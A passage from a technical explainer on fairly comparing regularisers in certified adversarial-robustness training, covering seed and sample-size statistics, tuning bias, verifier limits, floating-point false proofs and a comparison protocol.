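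The two L1 scores were also the best of the ten seeds, because the hyperparameters had been tuned on that seed. A result chosen in this way is usually too high. In the main results for the fully connected network, IBP's 74.0% is 3.5 points ahead of a variant of CROWN-IBP. If IBP's ten-seed average of 70.7% took the place of its best score, the lead would be 0.2 points. (The other method's score may be too high for the same reason.)

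### How many test images?

The test images are a sample too. If a model is provably stable on a share $p$ of all possible images, the standard error of the share measured on $N$ random images is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{N}}.$$

When certified accuracy $p$ is 50%, its standard error is 5 percentage points for 100 test images, 1.6 for 1,000 and 0.5 for 10,000. If two models with this accuracy are tested on separate samples of 100 images, the standard error of the difference between them is 7.1 points.

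Testing both models on the same images usually reduces this error, because images on which they agree cancel out. If $b$ images have a certificate only under model A and $c$ only under model B, the difference is $(b - c)/N$, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{b + c}/N$. Suppose A has certificates on 54 of 100 images and B on 49, with ten images certified only under A and five only under B. The standard error is then 3.9 points, so A's lead of 5 points is still inconclusive.

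Even 10,000 test images may be too few to separate the best methods. In the main results of Mao and colleagues, TAPS leads IBP by 15 images on MNIST at ε = 0.3. That lead is one standard error if the two methods' results differ on 225 images, and about two if they differ on only 50.

More images can't make up for too few seeds, or the reverse. In Le and Cao's MNIST networks, the seeds account for nearly all the variation, so adding images would hardly help. For a method with a deviation of 0.5 points across seeds, using only 100 images would be the main source of error. Extra seeds wouldn't remove that error, because every network would be tested on the same 100 images.

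### Tuning, accuracy and time limits

Mao and colleagues found unequal tuning throughout the literature on certified training. It can make one of two equally good regularisers look better, because trying more settings gives more chances of a lucky run. Suppose that every setting has the same true certified accuracy and that results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the best of 5 runs will be 5.8 points above the true accuracy and the best of 20 runs 9.3 points above it, so the regulariser with 20 runs will appear 3.5 points better. Retraining the chosen setting with new seeds removes this bias.

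*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* tuned IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP with an automatic search that tried 300 settings for each method on each benchmark. The search varied the learning rate, the L1 penalty, the length of the training phases and the method's own parameters. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it improved the ordinary accuracy of CROWN-IBP by nearly 6% over the best earlier results. At 8/255, all four methods contributed to the set of best results, so the older methods were still competitive.

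The study also reports a Pareto front for each method, rather than a single setting, so that two regularisers can be compared at the same ordinary accuracy. The front is the set of settings that no other setting beats on both ordinary and certified accuracy. For example, a setting with 76% ordinary and 63% certified accuracy keeps one with 75% and 61% off the front, but not one with 80% and 60%. On TinyImageNet, SABR was better where ordinary accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP where certified accuracy was high, so comparing one setting of each could have favoured either method.

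Tuning on the test images, which the study describes as common practice, also inflates the results. In the study's experiments, tuning on a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images instead gave every method a worse front at both values of ε. This may have left fewer images for training, which could explain part of the drop.

Time limits mattered less for these networks. Cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left the CIFAR-10 fronts unchanged and reduced verification time for SABR at 2/255 from 1,585 to 227 hours. TinyImageNet needed a limit of 250 seconds. However, these networks had certified training. With ordinary regularisers, a short limit may change the ranking if one leaves many more inputs undecided than the others. Faster hardware has a similar effect to a longer limit, so all the networks should be verified on the same machine.

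### When the proof is wrong

All these calculations assume that every certificate is valid. Proofs about networks usually treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. In the 32-bit floating-point arithmetic that many networks use, $10^8 + 1$ rounds to $10^8$, so $10^8 + 1 - 10^8$ comes to 0 if the computer works from left to right, and to 1 if it subtracts $10^8$ from $10^8$ before adding 1. If a verifier's lower bound on the lead is barely above zero, rounding in the verifier or the network can make the certificate false.

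Le and Cao cite two studies of floating-point errors in verification. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found counterexamples to false robustness claims and constructed networks that exploit the weaknesses of incomplete verifiers. Manino and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, built a benchmark aimed at such errors, on which 3% of the verifiers' verdicts were wrong. The rate on ordinary test images is probably lower, because the benchmark targets hard cases. False proofs distort the ranking more if they are more common for one regulariser than for the others, and barely affect it if they are equally common for all of them.

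A bug in the certifier could create a false difference between regularisers. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined a certifier by Leino and colleagues that divides margins by a global Lipschitz bound. They trained an ordinary MNIST network, then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. This leaves the network's predictions unchanged, but a bug made the certifier compute far too small a Lipschitz constant. The certifier reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% on the 10,000 test images at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.58, but Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the images it had called robust. The bug arises in models with small weights, so it could in principle favour strong weight decay.

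The certifier's method had a further weakness. It estimated the spectral norm of each layer by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by $W^\top W$ and measures how much $W$ stretches the result. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so the certified radius can come out too large. Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration instead. It replaces the matrix with $W^\top W$, which squares the singular values, and repeats this $n$ times. The square root of the sum of squared entries is never below the largest singular value, so its $2^n$-th root is a valid upper bound. These are both estimates for a matrix with singular values 3 and 2, with power iteration starting from an equal mix of the two directions:

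| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.55 | 3.61 |
| 1 | 2.86 | 3.14 |
| 2 | 2.97 | 3.01 |

Tobler and colleagues wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks a proof that the code meets its specification. The certifier calculates with exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. Its certified accuracy was slightly lower than the unverified certifier's on the same networks, by 0.01 points on MNIST, 0.03 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.22 on CIFAR-10.

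The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, and Tobler and colleagues acknowledge that some floating-point issues remain. The certifier also relies on a global Lipschitz bound, so its certificates for networks trained with only weight decay or dropout would probably be too small to compare.

### A protocol for a fair comparison

These steps address each source of error in turn:

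1. Fix the architecture, norm, values of ε, verifier and smallest difference of interest before looking at any results. Include several values of ε, because a score on a steep part of the curve exaggerates small differences in radius.
2. Give every regulariser the same number of tuning runs, and choose settings on validation images. This prevents unequal tuning and keeps the test images unseen.
3. Keep several settings per regulariser and compare them at equal ordinary accuracy. Use the same training length, or include an early-stopped network as a control.
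4. Train the chosen settings again with about ten new seeds each, and put the standard deviation into the sample-size formula. If it calls for more seeds than the budget allows, look for a larger difference or compare average radii.
5. Certify every network on the same random sample of test images. A thousand images keep the standard error of each score below 1.6 points, and the shared sample usually reduces the error of the difference further.
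6. Use one machine and one time limit, and report proved, refuted and undecided inputs separately. Check whether the undecided inputs could reverse the ranking.
7. Attack the certified inputs as well, in the arithmetic that the deployed network will use. Any success within ε exposes a false proof. Treat bounds very close to zero as undecided, and use a formally verified certifier where one can handle the network.
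8. Report the average difference with a confidence interval that covers both seeds and images, for example by resampling both. Ten networks tested on 1,000 images are not 10,000 independent results. With ten seeds per regulariser, a seed deviation of 5 points and an observed lead of 6, the seeds alone give a 95% interval from 1.3 to 10.7 points.
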